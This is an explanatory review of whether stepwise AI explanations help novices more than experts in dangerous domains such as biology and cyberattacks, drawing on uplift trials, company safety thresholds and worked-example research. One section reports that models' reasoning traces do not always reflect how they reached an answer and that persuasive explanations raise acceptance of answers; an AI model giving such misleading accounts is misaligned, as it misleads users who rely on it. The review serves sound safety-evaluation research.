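# Whether Step-by-Step AI Explanations Help Novices More Than Experts in Dangerous Domains

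## Uplift, expertise and how a gain is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can answer a technical question with a complete step-by-step solution and explain the reason for each step. Research on teaching has found that such solutions help beginners most and can slow down people who already know the subject (the expertise reversal effect). If the same holds when people ask a chatbot about biology or computer security, unskilled attackers would gain more than skilled ones.

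If detailed answers mostly help beginners, more people become able to attempt serious harm. If they mostly help experts, the number of capable people stays about the same, but those people become more dangerous. AI companies plan for the two cases separately. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. A separate threshold covers models that could give a well-resourced team the rare expertise it would need to make a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. For these models, the company recommends safeguards strong enough to withstand well-staffed attackers.

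### Terms

Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other resources they would have, usually the internet. A chatbot that correctly repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who would have found the textbook anyway. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, similarly define uplift as the gain over search engines, public documents and ordinary software. But Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, found that leading organisations' definitions contradict one another. The research institute RAND counts any improvement in human performance, the UK government's AI institute focuses on bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the term for the improvement of one model over an earlier one. Although the word suggests an improvement, uplift can be zero or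 negative.

A novice has little or no training in the domain, and an expert has substantial training or professional experience, but each study draws the line differently. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set a minimum and a maximum level of training for their non-experts. In biology, participants had to have completed at least one college-level course but not a degree. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" as a novice, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as its example of such a background. A biology graduate would therefore belong to Anthropic's lower group but be ineligible for Gupta and colleagues' non-expert group.

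Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with some university biology may benefit more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, the gain rises with knowledge among people who know little, even if it falls among those who know more. A study with only two groups could therefore find that the gain rises or falls with knowledge, depending on where it draws the line between them.

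A stepwise explanation is an answer that gives the steps to a solution in order, with reasons. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, and the text it produces while working is its reasoning trace. Depending on the product, users see the trace in full, in summary or not at all. A reasoning model can produce a long trace and then give a one-line answer, and a model without this training can still write out steps on request. Evidence that reasoning models help novices therefore does not by itself show that stepwise explanations help them.

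### How a trial measures uplift

People who choose to use a chatbot differ from people who don't, so simply comparing the two groups reveals little about the chatbot's effect. Researchers address this problem with randomised trials. In 2025 a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Active Site recruited 153 novices and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups worked on the same basic laboratory tasks for eight weeks. One group could use language models, while the control group had only the internet. Random assignment spreads talent, patience and earlier knowledge roughly evenly between the groups, so if one does better by more than luck would explain, the models are the likely cause.

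The meaning of an uplift trial's result depends on what the control group can use. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials, and heard of control groups with access to basic internet search, other software or even human experts. One interviewee said uplift is "always relative to something". OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Against that baseline, a new model may provide a great deal of uplift yet add little to what anyone can now download for free.

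Participants in control groups also sometimes use the AI they are supposed to go without. One interviewee expected more of this cheating than in a drug trial, where patients cannot easily get the drug themselves. Volunteers also have different motives from the attackers they represent. Another interviewee thought someone who had never used a chatbot would show little uplift today but might show much more after six months of practice.

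The larger difficulty for the question about explanations is that these trials usually compare access to a model with no access. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees, and 15 of them were randomised trials that compared access to a language model with a control. A participant with a chatbot gets facts, an order of steps and reasons for them, but also instant replies to follow-up questions and a way to check mistakes. The trials cannot show which of these produced any gain. To isolate the effect of stepwise explanation, researchers would have to give every participant the same model and vary only its answers, with full reasoned steps for half the participants and short answers for the rest. Comparing two models does not isolate this effect, because they differ in the information they can supply as well as in how they explain it. This limitation applies to the small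 *Beam* trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which novices planned with either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3.

A trial of novices alone also cannot show who gains more. That requires testing both novices and experts, with and without AI, and comparing the two gains. The comparison needs many more participants than measuring either gain by itself. METR adds that expert teams are harder to recruit, and that success on new research is harder to define than success on an established procedure. Vaccaro and colleagues would also test the model working alone. If it scores as well as the novices who used it, the novices may have done little more than pass on its output.

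### Learning and assisted performance

Someone with a chatbot open may do a task well and be no better at it the next day. Psychologists distinguish learning, which here means what a person can do later without help, from performance during practice. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning versus performance*, reviewed decades of research on the distinction and concluded that performance is often an unreliable measure of learning. With AI, the equivalent of performance during practice is assisted performance, or what a person can do while the tool is open.

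AI can improve people's performance while they use it but worsen their performance once it is removed. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 354 people to solve fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve problems and solved more of them than the control group. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. The people who had lost access solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group.

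Part of that gap may have come from how the researchers screened participants. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and the AI could help weak participants reach three. In a second experiment, with 667 people, they screened everyone on an unaided pretest instead, and the gap shrank, with the AI group scoring 71% and the controls 77%. Participants who said they mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, at 65%. Those who asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as the controls. But participants chose how to use the AI, so asking for answers may not have caused the lower scores.

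Other trials have found that AI helps people learn. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews one by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. Fan also describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues that varied the kind of help. School pupils with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss in the exam. Inferring learning from assisted scores does seem unsafe. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles and found that predictions from their AI-assisted results overestimated how well they would do alone.

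Whether assisted performance or learning matters more for misuse depends on whether the attacker still has help when they need it. Someone working at a keyboard can keep the chatbot open throughout, so assisted performance usually matters more. Learning matters more when the model refuses to answer, or when something goes wrong that the person can't describe well enough to ask about. The classic findings on worked solutions concern learning, whereas trials on dangerous tasks mostly measure assisted performance. Even sound classroom findings could therefore lead to wrong predictions about which attackers do better with a chatbot.

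Novices may even produce more through the habits that teach them least. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke a task into parts and reviewed the results critically, while novices more often copied and delegated. People tended to finish less work when they worked in ways that preserved their understanding.

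### One gain, several measures

Even a flawless trial can give two answers to "who gains more?". Take an invented task with six steps, all of which must succeed. There are no second attempts, and success at one step has no bearing on the next. Without AI, a novice has a 0.5 chance at each step and an expert 0.8. AI raises the novice's chance to 0.7 and the expert's to 0.9. The chance of finishing the whole task is the chance per step raised to the sixth power:

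- Novice: $0.5^6 \approx 1.6\%$ without AI, $0.7^6 \approx 11.8\%$ with it.
- Expert: $0.8^6 \approx 26\%$ without AI, $0.9^6 \approx 53\%$ with it.

With AI help, the novice is 7.5 times as likely to finish as before and the expert is twice as likely, but the novice's chance of finishing rises by 10 percentage points and the expert's by 27. Someone who reports the ratio will therefore conclude that AI mostly helps beginners, while someone who reports the percentage points will conclude that it mostly helps experts.

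The reversal comes from the length of the task:

| Steps in the task | Novice, without → with AI | Expert, without → with AI | Gain in points, novice / expert | Ratio, novice / expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 70% | 80% → 90% | 20 / 10 | 1.4 / 1.1 |
| 3 | 12.5% → 34.3% | 51.2% → 72.9% | 22 / 22 | 2.7 / 1.4 |
| 6 | 1.6% → 11.8% | 26.2% → 53.1% | 10 / 27 | 7.5 / 2.0 |

On a single step, the novice gains more by either measure. At three steps the gains in points are level, and from four steps on the expert gains more points, because a person who still fails three steps in ten rarely completes a long series. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to AI models and shows that, once accuracy per step is high, a small improvement lets a model finish much longer tasks.

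But real steps are rarely independent. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long chains of software tasks, one model passed about 95% of the segments when tested on them individually. If the segments were independent, it would complete about 35% of twenty-segment chains, but it completed 73%. Some of the difference probably comes from more lenient grading of the chains, and the test involved AI agents, not people. Still, the direction of the difference matters for the example. If the six steps always succeeded or failed together, the task would behave like one step, and the novice would gain more in points as well. On the same measure, novices may therefore gain more in a short computer exercise, while experts would gain more in a long project.

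Vaccaro and colleagues propose the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it as the main measure, partly because it allows comparison between tasks scored in different units. When nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio becomes infinite, and they treat that as a warning that the model has made a new capability possible. However, the ratio is unstable when successes are rare. If one of 80 people succeeds without AI and three of 80 succeed with it, the ratio is 3, but a single extra success in the control group would halve it.

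Gains can also be measured as time saved, which can apply to people who would have succeeded without AI. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, report a trial with 157 participants. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. On the easiest series of tasks, novices' completion rate also rose more, by 18 percentage points against 5. The two measures agree here, but the time differences and most of the completion gains were not statistically significant. Comparing only finishers can also understate the time saved, because if AI lets weaker people finish, their times count only in the AI group's average.

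A gain can also be measured by whether it takes a person past a fixed threshold. In the six-step example, if the threshold is a one-in-two chance of success, the expert is the greater concern, because AI lifts the expert over it and leaves the novice far below. If the threshold is one in ten, AI lifts the novice over it, while the expert was already above it. Company safety policies use thresholds of this general kind, stated more often in words than in numbers. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that states and other well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms, but that even a modest improvement for them matters more in absolute terms. They want uplift reported separately for each level of expertise, which would at least let readers choose their own measure.

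People who write about AI misuse disagree about who gains more. Some expect novices to gain most, because the model supplies what they lack. Others expect experts to gain most, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. A third group thinks the user's skill will hardly matter once AI agents, models that carry out steps themselves with tools, do the work. OpenAI's risk tiers for biology and chemistry cover all three possibilities. The second tier covers help to novices with known threats, and the third covers either help to experts with new threats or a system that completes the whole process without human intervention. The third possibility is already pressing in computer security, where OpenAI announced in 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model, after significant advances in its agentic coding.

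## Classroom experiments on worked examples

In the 1980s, the psychologist John Sweller and his colleagues found that beginners often learned more if they spent part of their problem-solving time studying finished solutions, or worked examples. For much of the twentieth century, many educators had believed that students learn to solve problems mainly by solving many of them. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) includes a typical worked example, about the probability of drawing a red ball and then a white one from a ballot box containing three red balls and two white ones, without putting the first ball back.

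1. Three of the five balls are red, so the chance of drawing red first is 3/5.
2. Four balls remain and two of them are white, so the chance of drawing white second is 2/4.
3. Both have to happen, so the answer is $3/5 \times 2/4 = 3/10$.

### Why the same steps can help a beginner and burden an expert

Sweller explains this with cognitive load theory. Working memory can hold only a few unfamiliar items at once, and only briefly. A beginner who gets the ball problem without the solution has to remember the numbers, the question and that the first ball stays out of the box. At the same time, they have to decide whether to add or multiply the two chances, and whether the second chance is out of five or four. According to Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, people with no relevant knowledge mostly try things at random and test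 whether they work. This search takes up the capacity they need to notice how the problem is built. They may arrive at 3/10 and still be unable to solve the next problem of the same type.

Long-term memory has no comparable limit. Over years of practice, people store schemas there, organised patterns that let them treat many details as one unit. The best-known evidence comes from chess experiments, described by Sweller and colleagues, in which players saw a board and then tried to reproduce it from memory. Masters did better than weekend players when the position came from a real game, but both groups got about 30% right when the pieces were placed at random. The masters' advantage came from having learned to recognise tens of thousands of positions and the best moves in each, rather than from a better memory in general.

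A worked example partly substitutes for the schema a novice lacks, because it shows them what to do next. Since they don't have to search for the next step, they can concentrate on understanding the steps, such as why the second fraction has a four in it. After several examples with different stories but the same structure, they may form the schema themselves.

Someone who already has the schema sees two draws with nothing put back and writes down $3/5 \times 2/4$ at once. This reader learns nothing new from the three steps but still has to match each one to what they already know. The matching takes more effort if they used a different method, such as counting ordered pairs of balls and finding that 6 of the 20 possible pairs are red and then white. Both methods are correct, but the reader has to work out that they agree.

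Kalyuga distinguishes intrinsic load, which comes from the difficulty of the material, from extraneous load, which contributes nothing to learning. Beginners without guidance waste mental capacity on searching, and experts with too much guidance waste it on cross-checking. On this account, people in between do best with guidance on only the parts they don't know. The theory also implies limits on the harm to experts, which Kalyuga expects especially where they cannot skip the redundant explanation. An expert with plenty of spare capacity should lose little more than the time spent reading a three-line explanation.

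### From algebra pupils to trade apprentices

The worked-example effect is the finding that beginners learn more from studying solutions than from solving the same problems themselves. It goes back to Sweller and Graham Cooper's 1985 paper on algebra. Matuschak, in his notes on the paper, traces the idea to research on chess expertise and to findings that searching for a solution slows learning. In the first of five experiments, Sweller and Cooper compared Year 9 pupils, Year 11 pupils and university mathematics students. The more experienced groups were better at remembering equations and at telling apart those that looked alike but needed different methods. This is consistent with the idea that experience in algebra, as in chess, consists largely of schemas.

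The other four experiments tested worked examples as a way to build those schemas. Students who studied examples finished the learning phase faster than students who solved conventional problems. They also solved later algebra problems faster and with fewer errors, but only when those problems had the same structure as the ones they had studied.

Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues (2001) then asked what happens as learners improve. They taught apprentices in mechanical trades to work with relay circuits, in which one electrical switch controls another. Some apprentices studied worked examples and others solved problems. The researchers tested them at several stages and gave everyone the same intensive training in between. Inexperienced apprentices did better and reported less mental effort after studying worked examples. Once the apprentices had more experience, those who solved problems did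 better.

The results of the individual experiments are less clear-cut. Kalyuga's 2007 review gives effect sizes for these and several related studies. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. In the table, a positive number means the group with more guidance did better.

| What the researchers compared | Early in training | After more training |
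|---|---|---|
| Relay programs: worked examples or problems | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Switching equations: worked examples or problems | −0.26 | −0.75 |
| Switching equations: worked examples or free exploration | 0.69 | −0.33 |
| Wiring diagrams, fault-finding test: with or without explanatory text | 1.89 | −0.88 |
| Animated diagrams: with or without narration | 1.18 | −0.62 |

The first two rows come from the 2001 study. In the first experiment, the advantage of worked examples shrank but did not reverse. In the second, the apprentices already knew something about the task, so solving problems worked slightly better than studying examples from the start, and its advantage grew later. Neither experiment alone shows worked examples going from a clear benefit to a clear disadvantage. Each had only 24 participants, about a dozen per group, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.8 in either direction.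 The other three rows show clearer reversals, but those experiments compared worked examples with free exploration or varied something other than worked examples.

Kalyuga, Ayres, Chandler and Sweller combined these findings in *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (2003), the first general statement of the idea. They argued that teaching methods that work very well for inexperienced learners can become ineffective or even harmful as learners gain experience. Their claim applies to far more than worked examples. In one series of experiments that Kalyuga reviews, fifth-graders understood a text better with definitions directly above difficult words, while university students understood it better with a separate glossary at the end, which they could ignore.

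The expertise reversal effect is about which of two teaching methods works better for a given learner. An expert who learns less from worked examples than from solving problems may still learn something from the examples, and may outscore every beginner. The effect also doesn't imply that beginners learn more overall. *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, by Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, pooled 8,776 effect sizes and found that, on average, prior knowledge barely predicts how much people gain, though results varied very widely between studies. Even if beginners need more guidance, the claim that they gain more from a given tool therefore needs separate evidence.

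### Taking the guidance away

If people need less guidance as they learn, teachers should remove it gradually, which researchers call fading. In backward fading, the learner first studies a complete solution, then supplies the last step of the next example, then the last two steps of the one after that, and so on until they solve a whole problem alone.

The right pace for fading out worked steps appears to depend on what the learner already knows. Kalyuga describes a dissertation by Jana Reisslein, who taught circuit analysis to first-year engineering students in three ways. Slow fading removed one worked step with every second example, fast fading removed one with every example, and a third group went straight to problems. Students with little prior knowledge did much better with slow fading than with fast fading (an effect size of 1.30), while more knowledgeable students did worse with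 it (−0.47). The less knowledgeable students also did better with slow fading than with immediate problem solving, but by only 0.51, so fast fading seems to have been worse for them than no examples at all. That is odd if beginners simply benefit from more guidance, but it may be chance, since each group had only around 20 students.

*Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment* (Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues, 2006) describes a larger experiment that changed only the order of the material. In it, 185 engineering students learned to calculate the resistance of simple circuits. One group saw a worked example and then solved a similar problem, another tried the problem before seeing the example, and a third had backward fading. On average the three methods did equally well, but students with low pretest scores did better with the example first, by 0.33,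 and those with high scores did better with the problem first, by 0.37.

Each of those two effects is smaller than its margin of error of about 0.5, so the evidence for a reversal depends on the contrast between them. The experiment does show that an overall average can hide opposite effects in two groups, so a trial that mixed weak and strong participants and found no difference could not rule out that the weak ones did better and the strong ones worse. The more knowledgeable students in this experiment still had worked examples, but trying the problem first helped them.

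### What the pooled studies show

With experiments this small, pooled estimates are more useful than any single result. Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, combined 181 effect sizes from 55 studies and found an average of $g = 0.48$ in favour of worked examples. Hedges' $g$ is an effect size with a correction for small samples:

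$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4\,df - 1}\right) \times \frac{\text{mean with examples} - \text{mean without}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Here $df$ is the number of participants in the two groups minus two. The correction reduces the effect size by about 3% in a study of 24 people and makes almost no difference in a large study. If the control group averages 60 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15, an effect of 0.48 would raise the average to about 67. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student with worked examples would do better than about 68% of the students without them.

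Effects vary widely around the average. An earlier version of the analysis, a poster by Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues (2022), reports effects from −1.80 to 4.66. In 41 of its 185 comparisons, students did worse with worked examples. The team attributed about 94% of the variation to real differences between studies and the rest to chance. At that stage they could not find the cause of these differences. Neither the students' school level, the type of example nor the area of mathematics made a significant difference.

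By 2023, researchers had found in classroom experiments that correct examples alone worked better than incorrect examples or a mixture of the two. Adler explains in *Worked Examples* that an incorrect example shows a common mistake and labels it as one. Even when labeled, errors seem to have made the examples less useful on average.

Worked examples produced smaller benefits in studies that included self-explanation prompts, questions such as "Why did they multiply the two probabilities?" that ask the learner to give the reason for a step, than in studies that didn't. The result surprised many teachers, and many researchers had expected the prompts to deepen understanding. Barbieri and colleagues suspect that students often gave poor explanations based on earlier misconceptions, according to Learning & the Brain's *Using "Worked Examples" in Mathematics Instruction*. If so, the prompts might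 still help people who know enough to explain the steps correctly.

Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) reports contrary evidence from a meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues, in which self-explanation prompts raised scores among learners studying worked examples, with an average effect size of 0.36. Bisra and colleagues examined what prompts add to learning, whereas Barbieri and colleagues examined whether the advantage of examples over ordinary practice was larger in studies with prompts than in studies without them. Those studies may also have differed in their students, topics and tests, so the negative result is weak evidence that explaining steps to oneself does harm. Because the 0.36 averages over different kinds of prompts, badly chosen ones could still do harm.

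The mathematics studies give little support to the expertise reversal effect. Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples helped students who had already had lessons on a type of problem about as much as students who were new to it. Adler reports that some of the studies found larger benefits for students with more prior knowledge, some for students with less, and some no difference.

Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod tested the reversal directly in *A cornerstone of adaptivity* (2025) by pooling 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 learners. According to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while those with a lot of prior knowledge did better with less, by 0.428. If scores follow a bell curve, the average knowledgeable learner with more support would score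 above only about a third of the knowledgeable learners with less support.

Age may explain much of the apparent conflict between the two meta-analyses. Tetzlaff and colleagues found the strongest reversal in higher education and had few studies from primary schools, while Barbieri and colleagues pooled mostly studies of algebra and geometry in middle and high schools. Barbieri and colleagues' comparison also involved a small difference in knowledge, since a pupil who has had a few lessons on a topic may still be a beginner. Tetzlaff and colleagues also found a smaller reversal in languages and the humanities than in other fields.

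The 2025 analysis also covers many kinds of support, so its numbers are not estimates for worked examples alone. Kalyuga's earlier review is similarly broad. About 40 of the nearly 50 effects it lists for knowledgeable learners are negative, but he collected findings associated with the reversal, not a random sample of teaching experiments. The claim that extra guidance helps beginners is firmer than the claim that it harms people who know more. The harm is plausible and has appeared many times, but its size depends heavily on the task and on what counts as knowing more.

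### How expert the experts were

In most of these studies, the experts are students slightly ahead of other students. In the circuit experiment, the pretest that separated the two groups consisted of a question about what electrical current is and problems that needed one application of Ohm's law. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) reports an experiment on statistics with 93 students, in which the researchers created "experts" by giving half of the students an introductory text with extra examples and illustrations. In another study that Kalyuga reviews, researchers taught primary school children to read a bus timetable and counted the same children as relative experts two weeks later.

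Kalyuga deliberately defines an expert narrowly, as anyone who can do one class of task fluently, and remarks that even preschool children can be experts at folding paper. This definition is sensible for testing the theory because, according to the theory, what matters is whether a person has a schema for the task. But a professional biologist would count as a novice at an unfamiliar technique in their own field, so it is risky to apply the results to people sorted by degrees or job titles.

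The few results on harder material suggest that even knowledgeable people can need support. One experiment in Kalyuga's review used a simulation of how gases behave. When middle-school students had to follow two quantities at once, added pictures helped those with little science knowledge and hindered those with more. When they had to follow all three, the pictures helped both groups. Kalyuga attributes this to the harder version overloading everybody. An expert at the limit of their knowledge may therefore benefit from a full solution, as a beginner does.

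Some people know too little to use help. In a study that Kalyuga also reviews, Seufert divided learners into three groups by prior knowledge and gave some of them help in connecting a scientific text with its pictures. The middle group benefited, but the lowest group lacked the basic concepts they needed to use the help. This pattern fits Chan and colleagues' suggestion that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners.

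The tasks are also short and well structured. Every circuit problem in Reisslein and colleagues' experiment had exactly three steps and one correct answer, and the computer showed the correct solution after one attempt. Worked examples may help less when a task differs from those in training. McDermott, Carolan and Gronowski (2012), in *Application of Worked Examples to Unmanned Vehicle Route Planning*, studied a less structured task and found mixed evidence that the benefit carries over to very different problems.

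The people who write these worked examples know the answers and have thought about the layout, which can determine whether the examples help. Atkinson and colleagues describe a geometry experiment by Tarmizi and Sweller in which the written explanation was separate from the diagram, so students had to look back and forth between them. The worked examples lost their advantage, and students who had solved ordinary problems were faster on the later test. When the researchers moved the explanation into the diagram, the advantage returned. Nobody has edited a chatbot's answer in this way or checked that it is correct.

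The benefit of worked examples may also depend on what the control group gets, but weak control groups cannot explain all of it. Critics suspected that worked examples looked good only because researchers compared them with having students solve problems without help. The two experiments in *The worked-example effect* compared them with problem solving in a Cognitive Tutor, a program that supports students as they work. In the first experiment, students who also had faded examples learned about as much as the others in less time. In the second, they again needed less time and also gained a deeper conceptual understanding.

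Nearly all of these results are also scores on a later test that students took without the example, so they measure learning rather than assisted performance. The finding that guidance can hold experts back may not apply to experts who still have the solution open, because they can copy it without getting a worse result.

### Boredom, effort and physical skill

The reversal may come from motivation as well as working memory. Self-determination theory holds that people work harder when they feel competent, connected to others and in control of what they do. Support can make a beginner feel more competent and closer to the teacher. The same support takes control away from someone who knows the subject, and they may get bored and stop trying. Tetzlaff and colleagues list this among the possible causes.

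The two explanations imply different outcomes for experts who choose their own help. If detailed solutions harm experts through boredom and loss of control, experts who ask for one should suffer little harm because they chose it. If the harm comes from reconciling the text with a schema, asking for the solution won't prevent it unless the expert also skips the familiar parts. The experiments cannot show which is correct because the researchers assigned the materials.

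Some direct evidence supports the memory account. In the wiring-diagram study, trained participants rated the diagrams without text as easier to learn from. But people may be poor judges of their own mental effort, as the encyclopedia article *Expertise reversal effect* also cautions. In the glossary experiments, the time students spent looking at definitions, which does not depend on self-assessment, also fitted the idea that experienced readers were processing material they did not need.

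A third possibility is that gaps in a text make knowledgeable readers think. In a 1996 study that Kalyuga discusses, McNamara and colleagues gave people a science text with or without additional explanations. Readers with little background knowledge did better with the fuller version, but knowledgeable readers did better with the sparser one on questions that required inference or problem solving. The researchers attributed this to knowledgeable readers engaging more actively with the sparser text. On questions about what the text stated, however, both groups did better with the fuller version.

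Similar reversals also occur outside the classroom, in performance as well as in learning. Kalyuga, Rikers and Paas (2012), in *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance*, compare research on medicine, technical training and sport. In some situations, less experienced medical students remember the details of specific cases better than experienced practitioners. This advantage is narrow, since a doctor can forget details of a case and still treat the patient correctly.

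The sports studies are closer to skilled work with the hands. Novice players performed well when they concentrated on their technique or on accuracy, but experienced players did worse under those conditions and better when they had to be fast. This is probably because practice has made their movements automatic, and attending to each part interferes with them. If laboratory technique works the same way, an experienced worker might do worse while deliberately following every written step. However, the players were told where to focus their attention rather than given a solution to read, so the size of any such effect in a laboratory is unknown.

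## From textbook examples to chatbot answers

Someone who types the ball problem into a chatbot will probably get the same three steps that a textbook would print. A textbook's author checks the solution first, but a chatbot's user usually has no such assurance, and beginners are the least able to check it themselves. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which some Turkish school pupils used a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and most of them simply asked it for the answer. The chatbot was right only 51% of the time, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, and pupils copied its mistakes onto their practice sheets. Models have since become far better at school mathematics, so that error rate is out of date, but pupils may still copy whatever answer they get.

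A teacher chooses examples for a particular class and removes steps as the pupils improve. A chatbot answers whatever the user asks, and its tenth answer tends to be as complete as its first unless the user asks for less. According to cognitive load theory, such complete answers suit a beginner at first but get in the way later. An expert who asks for only the missing step, however, avoids most of the redundant text that burdened trained learners in the classroom experiments, so the problem the theory predicts for experts should apply less to chatbots than to textbooks.

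The learners in those experiments mostly took the test later and alone, whereas chatbot users often just want the task done and can copy the answer. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of participants who had AI said they had used it mainly to get answers.

Being able to ask follow-up questions may help people who cannot learn from a fixed text. The least knowledgeable learners in Seufert's study could not use the help they got because they lacked basic concepts. With a chatbot, they could have asked what those concepts meant. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave undergraduates access to ChatGPT while they studied an unfamiliar topic, and 56% of them used it to explain concepts, more than used it for drafting. Still, users have to notice a gap in their knowledge before they can ask about it.

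### What users see of a model's reasoning

A model's reasoning trace is a separate text from the explanation in its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hide the trace and show users what appears to be a summary of it. DeepSeek's R1 model shows the full trace. OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS models show a readable commentary that differs from the text the models worked with.

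A trace is a poor substitute for a worked example, which an author writes for readers. Developers train models to produce traces that lead to correct answers, and a trace may include dead ends before the solution. Palod and colleagues also cite evidence that traces do not always reflect how a model arrived at its answer, and that sound reasoning in a trace is only loosely related to whether the answer is correct.

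To find out how these texts affect readers, the researchers gave 125 high-school graduates eight hard math, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from R1, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a small bonus for judging well. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five versions, which differed in what accompanied the answer.

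| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy of people who said they knew the answer | Accuracy of people who said they could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 80% | 47% |
| Full trace | 75% | 54% | 64% | 59% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 79% | 57% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 77% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 62% | 57% |

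In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the trace accepted many more correct answers than people who saw only the answer, but the two groups accepted wrong answers equally often. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by four percentage points, which is well within the margin of error because each percentage comes from about 100 judgments. These results support a milder conclusion than the paper's claim that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct.

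The last two columns look like an expertise reversal. The full trace raised accuracy by 12 points among people who could not solve the problem and lowered it by 16 among people who thought they knew the answer. However, the researchers chose problems that few participants would know, so the second figure rests on few judgments. The summary, which is closer to what most users now see, left people who thought they knew the answer about as accurate as they were with the answer alone. A short text is easy to skip, and Kalyuga expected redundant material to harm experts most when they cannot skip it. Even with the trace, people who could not solve the problem did only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

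Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether explanations make people rely too much on a model. Palod and colleagues cite one by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on the incorrect ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation. Participants also had the underlying evidence and often used it to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations. The two results are compatible if explanations are most harmful when people have nothing to check them against.

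The model's tone also matters. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked 58 people who were not security professionals to spot phishing emails or signs of a network intrusion. Participants worked first alone and then with a model, except for some of the phishing group, who did the reverse. They did better with the model, but they accepted its suggestions more readily when it sounded certain, even when it was wrong. The size of the benefit is unclear because each person judged only a handful of items. Everyone in the intrusion group also worked alone first, so practice may account for some of their improvement.

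In all these experiments, people judged a claim or an answer. Someone who carries out a procedure may get feedback from the task, such as a program failing to run, that reveals an error they would not have found by reading alone.

### Trials in schools and universities

Beginners can learn from steps that a model writes. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment in which 274 people worked on mathematics problems with help from ChatGPT, from human tutors or from no one. Their scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's help and by 1.85% with none. The difference between ChatGPT and the human tutors was small enough to be due to chance. The Decoder describes an experiment with nearly 1,200 people in which GPT-4's mathematics explanations also helped participants do better later, when they worked without help. GPT-4 wrote the explanations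 in advance, so participants could not ask it to do the work for them.

In Bastani and colleagues' trial, pupils who could copy answers from the plain chatbot later did worse in the exam than the control group. The version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided this loss, but according to Knowledge at Wharton, it also drew on material from teachers, so its help was probably correct more often. The pupils with the plain version may therefore have done worse because they copied answers, because they studied wrong ones, or both.

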